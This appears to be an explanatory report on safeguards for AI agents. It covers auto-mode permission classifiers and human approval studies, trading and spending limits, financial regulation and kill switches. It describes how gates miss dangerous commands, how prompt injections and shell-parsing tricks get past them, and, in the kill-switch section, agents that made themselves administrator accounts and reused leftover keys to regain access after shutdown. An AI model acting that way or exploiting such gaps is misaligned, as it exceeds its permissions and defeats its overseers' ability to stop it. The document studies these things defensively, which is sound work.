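Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, but it stayed optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through a cloud provider.

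Auto mode has been the default on every plan and provider since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. The change had arrived by 12 November, when Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.322. It applies to sessions a person starts in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Claude Code starts scripted runs in manual mode and refuses any action in them that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also start in manual mode. Any administrator can turn auto mode off.

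### The March results

Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and the gate blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions. It let through 17 per cent of the 52 overeager actions Anthropic had collected from employees' sessions, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

The quick filter alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The slower review removed most of these false alarms but, in doing so, let through more of the dangerous actions.

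The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which could also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, but the classifier might treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version that was an overall improvement.

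### What the rates mean in practice

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the gate blocks 8.3 of the dangerous ones on average and lets 1.7 through. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Of the roughly 48 actions it blocks, about one in six is dangerous.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how many actions are assumed to be dangerous. It would be about one in 50 if only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about two in three if 100 were.

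False alarms at this rate are tolerable because the agent deals with most of them. After a refusal, it tries something else and usually finishes the job. A system that sent every flagged action to a person would need a much lower false-positive rate. With the quick filter alone, the developer would have to review about 850 false alarms to find nine dangerous actions.

The 1.7 actions that pass are the bigger concern. One might delete a scratch file, which nobody would mind, or it might delete the live database. Either counts as one miss in the false-negative rate, so the rate doesn't measure how much damage the misses will do.

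### How closely people read approval requests

The usual alternative to auto mode is for a person to approve each command. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

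A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of the actions. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. This isn't proof either, because users who prefer another design may reject a safe plan.

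The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. Without a model to review their agents' actions, these people would often have no review at all.

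### The August experiment

Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

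The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

In this study, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, but a person would have had to approve or reject every action.

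The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts don't work well, but it has several limits. Anthropic designed the study, published the results and sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer might be more careful with her own company's database. Still, the testers blocked so few bad commands that real developers could block several times as many and still approve most of them.

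The planted commands may also have made the classifier look more accurate than it is. In the March test, its typical mistake was to treat something the user had said as consent. When a planted command is unrelated to the conversation, the user has said little that the classifier could mistake for consent. The study gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the classifier, so it doesn't show how much harmless work either would have stopped.

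The experiment also does not compare the classifier with a careful expert. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if the review differs from the prompts in the study. Asking less often will not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six even early in a session. A useful prompt would also show what is at stake, such as how many rows the command will delete from a live database.

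### Real sessions and commissioned tests

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions involved real projects, which addresses one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

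Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

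Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The models themselves were resisting nearly all of the attacks, since the same attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without the gate. A gate made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, a fall of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since changed the reviewer, so this result may be out of date.

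### Independent tests

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) cites an audit in which a model judge had a recall near 18 per cent, meaning that it missed about 82 per cent of real problems (its false-negative rate). This is the most alarming independent figure, but it has little to do with auto mode.

The audit in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) covers an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers read its conversations and compared their findings with the automatic verdicts. The automatic gate caught 2 of 9 recurring faults in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. The 18 per cent figure pools several batches with different counting methods, and Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a rough order of magnitude.

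The model in that system scored the quality of conversations and could not stop an action. It also flagged more than the 18 per cent figure suggests, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate did not use the model's scores, and failed a conversation only for faults such as a missing reply. The 18 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of dangerous shell commands that a classifier would catch. The case does show that a model can detect a problem without preventing it if its warnings aren't used in the decision.

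Xu found a related fault in an agent that builds small interactive programs. Nine of its 13 automatic checks gave no detectable indication of whether the finished program worked. Some checks had to run the program first. They skipped 144 of 895 broken programs as unsafe to run, and the log recorded each skipped check as a pass. Claude Code avoids this last mistake when Anthropic's server reviews its actions, because it refuses any action for which the server returns no verdict.

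*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, running auto mode through the official Claude Code program on two sets of tasks. The 682 tasks in SABER are development requests that can cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password. In the 102 tasks of YoloFS-Ext, which Wu and colleagues built themselves, an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always an error.

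| Gate | SABER tasks ending in harm | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode's results are much weaker here than in Anthropic's studies. But the classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's model, and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash. The runs without a gate also used a different harness, so the gate may not account for all the difference in the table. On the hidden-harm tasks, the nine-point gap between auto mode and no gate could easily be chance.

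The percentages also count whole tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything dangerous, so the 14.8 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent. Still, the results show a type of harm that a gate reading only the conversation and the command will often miss. In one task, the user asked for a database update with the command "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it, but the project's own files made it delete three tables too.

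Caper, a gate built by Wu and colleagues, deals with this by running the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, cuts off the network, runs the command and records which files change and which connections the program attempts. A model receives a short report of these effects together with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In the database task, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

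The report of effects also reduced false alarms. The same model blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins without the report, because it could not tell them from the dangerous versions, and 1.0 per cent with it. The gate took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide.

Wu and colleagues are independent of Anthropic, but they compared auto mode with their own invention, partly on tasks they designed. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a program that behaves well during the trial run. Caper also can't undo anything outside its container. At PocketOS, a trial run would have revealed an attempt to contact Railway, but not what Railway would do with the request.

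### When the gate or the prompt is wrong about the command

A gate can also fail by misinterpreting a command. In November 2026, Li reported that all eight coding agents he tested sometimes approved a command as harmless when the shell, which interprets it separately, would do something the agent's rules prohibited. The safest remedy is for the gate to run exactly what it checked, without passing the original text to a second program to interpret.

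An approval prompt can also mislead the person reading it. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz showed that approval prompts in several coding tools could misdescribe the file the agent was about to change, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. In one tool, the change had already happened by the time the prompt appeared. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, and the researchers had no evidence of real attacks.

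Anthropic rejected the finding, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the project and had approved the change. Later versions of Claude Code do identify the real file. The argument is unconvincing because a user who agrees to a change in one file has not agreed to a change in another, however carefully they read the prompt.

### Confirming each trade

An investor could similarly require a trading bot to get their approval before placing each order. None of the tests above involved trades, but they suggest where this could work.

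Approving each action suits an investor whose bot trades a few times a week. Suppose the bot proposes buying 100 shares at no more than $50. The investor receives a message on her phone, checks the order and approves it ten minutes later. The price limit protects her during the delay, because the order won't go through if the price has risen to $51. She may miss a good trade, but a long-term investor can usually accept that.

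An agent built on Claude Code can already work this way. The maker of an outside tool can mark it as needing a person's answer, and neither the user's rules nor the classifier can answer for that person. A confirmation in the broker's app would be stronger because it would also cover orders from any other program that had obtained the investor's key.

The approval prompt should be built from the order itself and the broker's records, not from the agent's description. A prompt showing the whole balance leaving the wallet would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift, while one that repeated what the agent believed it was doing would have looked fine.

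An approval should also apply to one exact order and expire after a short time. Zhang and colleagues describe customers who asked the coffee agent about caffeine before saying "just confirm my order". By then the proposal was several messages back, and the agent could lose track of it or change the price. A trading system can avoid this by comparing the order it is about to send with the one the investor approved, much as QuantHarness does with strategy files.

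Confirmation becomes less useful as the number of orders grows. In *TradeTrap*, the agent with reversed instructions made 391 trades in a month, or about 17 a day. An investor has time to answer that many prompts, but after three days she would have seen more than 50. After that many prompts, the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about one dangerous command in 20. They saw their prompts in a single session, so an investor might stay alert for longer, but she would still be approving mostly routine orders.

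Confirming every action becomes impossible when a system acts too quickly. Knight Capital's faulty system averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second. Even a model judge that takes three seconds would be too slow for a bot that has to react within milliseconds. Only fixed rules are fast enough, so firms rely on pre-trade controls.

Requiring approval for urgent sales is a problem even with slow bots. If the market falls at night, a bot that needs permission to sell will keep losing money until its owner wakes up. The owner could let it sell without asking, but then it might also sell everything because of a false news report, as the language models in Wang and Saxena's tests often did. A person who has to confirm the sale at least has a chance to check the report.

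If many investors had to approve each of their bots' trades, their sales would reach the market at different times, which might soften a crash like the one Wang and Saxena simulated. Nobody has tested this in a real market, and frightened investors might all approve sales at once.

If a bot trades too often for the investor to approve each order, she can approve a plan instead. She might allow it to spend up to $2,000 today on five named shares and require her permission for anything else. She makes one decision that deserves her attention, and software can check every order against the plan without asking her again.

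## Spending limits and checks on orders

Software can check each order against an investor's plan only if the plan uses terms a program can compare, such as amounts, prices and lists of shares. An instruction like "trade carefully" has to be restated as specific limits, such as "spend no more than $2,000 today." The choice of what to limit also matters, because a bot can stay within a limit on one quantity and lose money through another.

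### What each limit measures

| Limit | What it restricts | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | The value or number of shares in one order | No order above $10,000 | Many small orders |
| Order-rate cap | Orders, changes and cancellations in a given period | 10 a minute | A few very large orders |
| Turnover cap | Everything bought and sold in a given period | $100,000 a day | A fall in the price of shares the bot already holds |
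| Exposure cap | The value of positions held at one time | $50,000 | The cost of constant buying and selling |
| Loss cap | Money lost since a starting point | Stop after losing $1,000 in a day | A loss that arrives in a single jump |
| Price limit | The worst price an order may accept | Buy at no more than $50 | Buying far too much at a fair price |

Turnover and exposure are easy to confuse. If a bot buys $10,000 of shares and sells them a minute later, its turnover is about $20,000, but its exposure is back to zero. A bot that owns $50,000 of one stock and is short $50,000 of another can lose money on both, so it is safer to limit the sum of the two positions, $100,000, than the difference, which is zero.

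An order-rate cap covers orders that never trade. In FMSB's example, a hypothetical manipulator places large orders and quickly cancels them. It might have almost no turnover, but each order and cancellation would count towards the cap.

A loss cap can measure realised losses or the value of the whole account. A loss is realised only when the bot closes the position, so a bot that bought at $50 and still holds at $40 has no realised loss. It could hold every losing share and never reach a cap on realised losses. A drawdown cap counts these losses too, because it measures how far the account's value, including open positions, has fallen from its highest point.

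Whoever writes an order sets its price limit, and that may be the bot. A price collar is a separate check by the broker or exchange, which rejects orders priced too far from the current price. With a 3 per cent collar on a $50 share, the broker would reject an order to buy at $60, even if the bot had set $60 as its limit.

### Why one cap is not enough

Suppose the only control on a bot is a cap of C dollars per order. If the bot sends r orders a second and runs for T seconds before something stops it, its turnover can reach C × r × T. With a $10,000 cap, five orders a second and 60 seconds, that is $3 million.

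The bot could do this without ever holding much, so an exposure cap would not stop it. It might buy $10,000 of shares, sell them, and repeat. Each trade costs money through fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. If that cost is 0.1 per cent of the value traded, the bot loses $3,000 in the minute, or $50 a second. After ten minutes it has lost $30,000.

Losses from price moves come on top. If an exposure cap lets the bot hold $50,000 of shares and their price falls by 5 per cent, it loses another $2,500. The two losses together are roughly:

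loss = (trading cost × turnover) + (price move × exposure)

In the example, that comes to $5,500. A cap of 10 orders a minute would reduce the trading cost to $100 a minute, which would still add up to $39,000 over a trading day of six and a half hours. A turnover cap of $100,000 a day would limit the trading cost to $100 a day. Neither cap would affect the $2,500.

The 0.1 and 5 per cent figures are assumptions, and both can be too low. Trading costs rise in shares that few people trade, and a large enough order moves the price against the bot that sent it. A $50,000 exposure cap that is reasonable for shares in a large company may therefore be far too high for shares in a tiny one.

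### What the rules require

American law makes brokers responsible for limiting and checking orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

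The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer's bot cannot raise its own limits. A broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker perform some regulatory checks, such as checking for shares that a person may not trade, but the first broker remains responsible for those checks.

The rule's stated aim is to limit the broker's financial exposure, so these limits may not protect customers from losses. A bot could lose all of a customer's $5,000 deposit through bad but properly sized trades without crossing a threshold or costing the broker anything.

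The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) covers investment firms that trade with algorithms. Article 15, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires these firms to have price collars, caps on the value of an order and the number of shares in it, and a cap on the number of messages, including those that change or cancel orders. Firms must also set limits on market and credit risk and adjust them as prices and trading conditions change.

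Article 15 also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once the strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This addresses the kind of fault that occurred at Knight Capital, where software kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and the exception must be temporary and limited to a specific trade. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader cannot override a block alone.

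*Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to run their own price collars and caps on order value and size. An exchange can use these controls to reject an enormous order, but it can't tell whether a $10,000 order is too large for the person who placed it.

None of these provisions specifies a numerical threshold. Firms choose their own, so a firm can have every listed control and still set a threshold so high that the control rarely blocks anything.

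### How orders get past a simple limit

Suppose a bot has a $50,000 exposure cap and already holds $42,000 of shares. It sends two $8,000 orders at the same moment. The check on the first order adds $8,000 to $42,000, gets $50,000 and lets the order through. The check on the second also starts from $42,000, because the first order has not traded yet, so it lets that order through too. The bot's exposure reaches $58,000.

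To prevent this, the software has to check the limit and reserve the money in one step that no other order can interrupt. It then reserves the remaining $8,000 for the first order, which leaves nothing for the second. If the first order expires, the software releases the reservation. If only half of the order trades, that half becomes exposure and the other half stays reserved.

If the connection is lost, the software may have no record of whether an order reached the exchange. It should keep the reservation until the broker confirms what happened. Sending the order again could buy the shares twice, so each order needs a unique number that lets the broker recognise a repeat.

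Article 15 partly supports this design. It requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it, so they can't wait until the order is executed. It doesn't mention simultaneous checks, but firms can't reliably keep to a limit if two orders can both use the same unused part of it.

Splitting an order is an even simpler way to get past a cap, and firms often do it for good reasons. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the British regulator that oversees the soundness of large banks and investment firms, describes an example at Citigroup's London business in May 2018. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for one order.

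Citigroup's staff split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. The larger order reached the closing auction with no price limit. The smaller one missed it, and the staff noticed too late that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's cap had worked on each order, but it could not check the orders against each other. A price limit on the purchase would probably have helped more. Citigroup later required a senior manager's approval for orders without a price limit.

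A limit based on the owner's deposit is ineffective if the bot uses leverage, which means trading with borrowed money. A bot with $10,000 that can borrow another $40,000 can hold $50,000 of shares. A 5 per cent fall costs a quarter of the deposit, and a fall of more than 20 per cent leaves the owner in debt. Futures and some options have a similar effect without an ordinary loan. The cap therefore has to apply to the full value at risk, which can be much larger than the amount the bot paid.

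Price gaps are the main weakness of loss caps. Suppose a bot holds 1,000 shares worth $50 each and is set to sell if the price falls to $47.50, which should limit the loss to $2,500. The company announces bad news overnight, the shares open at $40, and the bot sells at that price, losing $10,000. If the bot were set not to sell below $47, it would still hold the shares, and the price could fall further. An exposure cap is more dependable here because it limits how many shares the bot holds before the bad news arrives.

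### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Citigroup's London business made a much larger error on 2 May 2022. No AI was involved, but the case is a good test of pre-trade controls because the broker's checks work the same way for orders from people and bots.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

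The trader checked the value before continuing, but the data feed for the field they looked at was unavailable, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

Citigroup's traders could override its soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The bank's order software had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, but both applied to each company's shares separately.

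| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Selling algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Algorithm's controls suspended some orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Other orders stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

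The hard blocks stopped 56 per cent of the basket by value, but what remained was still more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The reduction was partly luck, because the trading system rejected the next seven orders over missing data and market holidays.

A $2 billion limit on each of 349 orders allows a basket of $698 billion. A bot that sends many orders, each below its cap, creates the same problem. Citigroup needed a hard limit on the basket's total, which its equivalent desk in New York had used since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole basket. A hard block on orders above 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading would also have stopped it. Citigroup applied that block to orders it sent directly to exchanges but not to those sent through its algorithms.

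Within two weeks, Citigroup added both controls in London and cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million. The new cap on a basket was $4 billion, the same as in New York. That would catch a $444 billion mistake, but it is 69 times the $58 million trade the trader intended. If a similar slip had turned $58 million into $2.9 billion, the basket would have passed, and its average order would have been about $8 million, far below the $250 million limit. The daily trading limit might have stopped some of those orders. A desk that sometimes needs to place very large trades can't set its cap near $58 million, but it can set lower caps for particular traders or types of trade.

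### Why the warnings failed

Citigroup's software produced 711 warnings about the basket, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. They all appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode every soft block with a single click, without having to scroll down.

The most useful warning would have been that the basket exceeded a $100 million soft limit, but the software lacked the data to calculate the total and displayed a message that it could not find the value. The missing data should have triggered a hard block, because nobody can judge whether to approve a basket without knowing its value.

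Better information alone would not have been enough. A final confirmation window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", perhaps because the earlier check had already convinced them that the order was right. The trader who made the mistake could also dismiss the warnings about it.

The selling algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

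One control in the algorithm suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more. Firms should therefore give a temporary increase an end date, so that the old limit returns unless somebody decides to keep the new one.

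### What Robinhood and Binance enforce

Robinhood, an American broker, opened its service to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had created accounts for their agents, according to Robinhood (2026).

The main limit is a separate account. Robinhood (2026) said in its launch statement that an agent can use only the money its owner deposits there. This protects the rest of the owner's money but not their privacy. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the owner's Robinhood accounts.

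At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. A customer who deposited $5,000 and didn't borrow could therefore lose at most $5,000. Robinhood said at launch that it would add options, futures and other products. It warns in its disclosures that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the deposit may become a less reliable limit on losses as the service expands.

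Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that by default customers review each trade before the agent places it. But the overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. The customer's remaining safeguards are then the limited deposit and whatever checks the broker applies to all orders.

Agents can also call a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings. Robinhood lists this tool separately from the one that places orders. Unless the broker also refuses the order, the language model can place it despite a warning, just as a trader at Citigroup could override a soft block.

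Neither help page describes a cap that customers can set on order size, turnover or daily loss. An agent could therefore lose most of the deposit in one afternoon without breaking any limit the pages describe. Robinhood leaves it to customers to monitor their positions.

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, seems to leave even more to its users. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* reports that Binance's service for AI agents has no built-in loss limits and relies on limits that users set on subaccounts. This comes from an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, so it is weaker evidence than Robinhood's own documents. The entry mentions no actual losses. If the report is right, the two services have a similar weakness, because the main limit on losses in both is how much money the owner makes available.

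Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, a consumer guide, advises customers to cap the size and value of orders and restrict the agent to certain shares, if their broker allows it. It also mentions Webull's read-only mode, which lets an agent do research but not trade. Finder earns money from companies it features, but this advice is meant to limit customers' risk.

*AI Trading Agents*, a blog post from the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex, recommends a drawdown limit, a cap on trading in each session and a list of permitted markets that excludes thinly traded assets. It suggests imposing these limits "at the agent level", but an agent that can edit its own settings could change them. It is safer to enforce the limits in a separate program that holds the exchange key and passes on only the orders that comply. Enforcement by the exchange is safer still, because its checks also cover orders from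 anyone who steals the key.

### Payment cards and agent wallets

A cap on total spending works better for purchases than for trades. A card with a $500 limit can pay out only $500, but a bot with $500 can trade many times that amount by buying and selling repeatedly.

Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change. The customer can also add a monthly limit or require approval for every purchase. Without the approval requirement, the agent can buy anything within the limits. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* says the agent can retrieve the card's details. A fake shop that tricks the agent into entering these details could charge the virtual card, but would not learn the number of the customer's main card.

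A spending limit does not check whether the agent bought the right thing. A $180 ticket to the wrong city fits within a $200 limit. Monthly limits also renew, so a $500 limit allows up to $6,000 of unwanted purchases in a year if nobody reads the statements.

Spending from a cryptocurrency wallet is harder to limit because anyone with the wallet's private key can authorise transfers. If the agent holds the key, there may be no bank or broker to refuse a payment. Bitfinex warns that thieves can empty such a wallet within seconds and that nobody can reverse the transfers.

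To enforce a spending policy, the owner has to keep the key that controls the money away from the agent, so that the agent can only request payments. The requests can go to a separate signing program, which authorises a payment only if its amount and recipient fit the owner's rules. Alternatively, the owner can put the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies the same rules.

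The policy has to cover permissions as well as transfers. On many blockchains, a wallet's owner can permit another program to take tokens later. Granting this permission moves no money, so it passes a check on the amount transferred, but it can let the program take all the tokens. The signing program should therefore reject such permissions or limit how many tokens they cover.

A limit in dollars also needs a reliable price. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift, for example, sold the tokens for a fraction of their estimated value. If an attacker can briefly make a token look almost worthless, a large transfer may appear to be under the limit. A second limit on the number of tokens would still apply regardless of price.

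### Budgets for a coding agent

Model providers usually charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes. The cost of running a coding agent can grow much faster than the number of steps because the harness resends the growing prompt at each step. If every step adds 2,000 words, the model reads 2,000 words at the first step and 4,000 at the second. Over n steps, it reads 2,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 words in total.

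Ten steps add up to 110,000 words and 100 steps to 10.1 million. At an assumed $4 per million words, the cost rises from 44 cents to about $40. Shorter prompts and discounts for repeated text reduce the cost, but a step limit is still a poor substitute for a dollar limit. A step limit can be useful as a second control, because an agent that has tried the same repair 50 times probably needs help.

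Parallel agents, like parallel orders, can each stay within a limit and together overspend. If Claude Code splits a job among a thousand copies of itself and each has a $5 budget, the job can cost $5,000. The copies need a shared budget, and the harness has to reserve money from it before each request. The length of the model's answer isn't known in advance, so the harness should reserve enough for the longest answer it allows and return what isn't spent.

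A budget for model usage doesn't cover cloud servers or anything else the agent rents. If an agent starts a server that costs $10 an hour on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the bill is $600, even if the agent stopped using it after five minutes. Some cloud budgets only send an alert when spending passes a threshold, and billing records can be hours out of date. A firm limit on the number and size of servers works sooner because the cloud provider can refuse a request that exceeds it before any cost arises.

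Spending caps don't limit harm to data. The request that deleted PocketOS's database cost practically nothing, so a one-dollar budget would have allowed it. Sending a customer list to a stranger costs just as little. A budget can also cause damage if it stops an agent partway through moving records between databases, leaving some in each. The developer can reduce that risk by making the move a single transaction, which the database either completes or reverses in full.

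## Kill switches, market halts and recovery

Some harmful actions will get past every gate and limit, and then somebody has to stop the agent. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it from acting further and, in trading, cancels its unexecuted orders. People use "stopping" for several different actions, and each can succeed while the others fail.

### What a stop can leave behind

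| Action | What it deals with | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the agent's process | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Open orders, positions, rented servers and other copies |
| Revoking its credentials | Requests made with those credentials | Programs on the local machine, and any other keys the agent has found or created |
| Cancelling open orders | Trades that have not happened yet | Positions, and new orders if the bot is still running |
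| Closing positions | Losses from later price moves | The loss so far and the cost of closing |
| Pausing a market | All trading in a share or a whole market | The faulty bot, which can carry on when trading resumes |
| Undoing what was done | Damage that is still reversible | The fault that caused it |

Suppose a bot holds 1,000 shares worth $50 each and has an open order to buy 500 more at $48. Its owner shuts the program down. If the price then falls to $48, the exchange can still fill the order, leaving her with 1,500 shares. If she cancels the order too, she still holds 1,000 shares, and a fall to $45 costs her $5,000.

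Selling the shares would end that risk, but a hurried sale can push the price down. Selling can also add risk if the bot holds two positions that offset each other. For example, a bot might own shares in one oil company and be short in another, so that the effects of a change in the oil price roughly cancel out. Closing only one position leaves the owner exposed to the other.

Stopping a coding agent can also leave its work half done. An agent might be moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each one from the old database after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000 records, neither database is complete. Revoking the agent's credential has the same effect and also prevents the agent from finishing or reversing the move. Unless the move was a single transaction, a person has to sort out the records.

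OpenAI's response to the July attack on Hugging Face shows that stopping AI agents can take many separate steps. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff stopped the hacking tests, shut down six workloads the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves, and restricted network access. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and had locked away the models, but it found another copy on 29 July. Ending earlier test runs had not been enough because they left behind key material, which agents running a different model found and used on 19 July to regain administrator access.

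### What European law requires

European investment firms that trade with algorithms must have a kill switch. Article 12 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel everyone's orders to withdraw those of one faulty algorithm.

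ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems can meet the legal requirement for a kill switch with a combination of switches and procedures instead of a literal button. A single decision by the firm must still be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once.

Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so it does not require a firm to close positions or reverse completed trades. Cancelling orders also does not by itself stop an algorithm from sending new ones. Article 12 would have done little to limit Knight Capital's losses, which came from orders that had already been executed.

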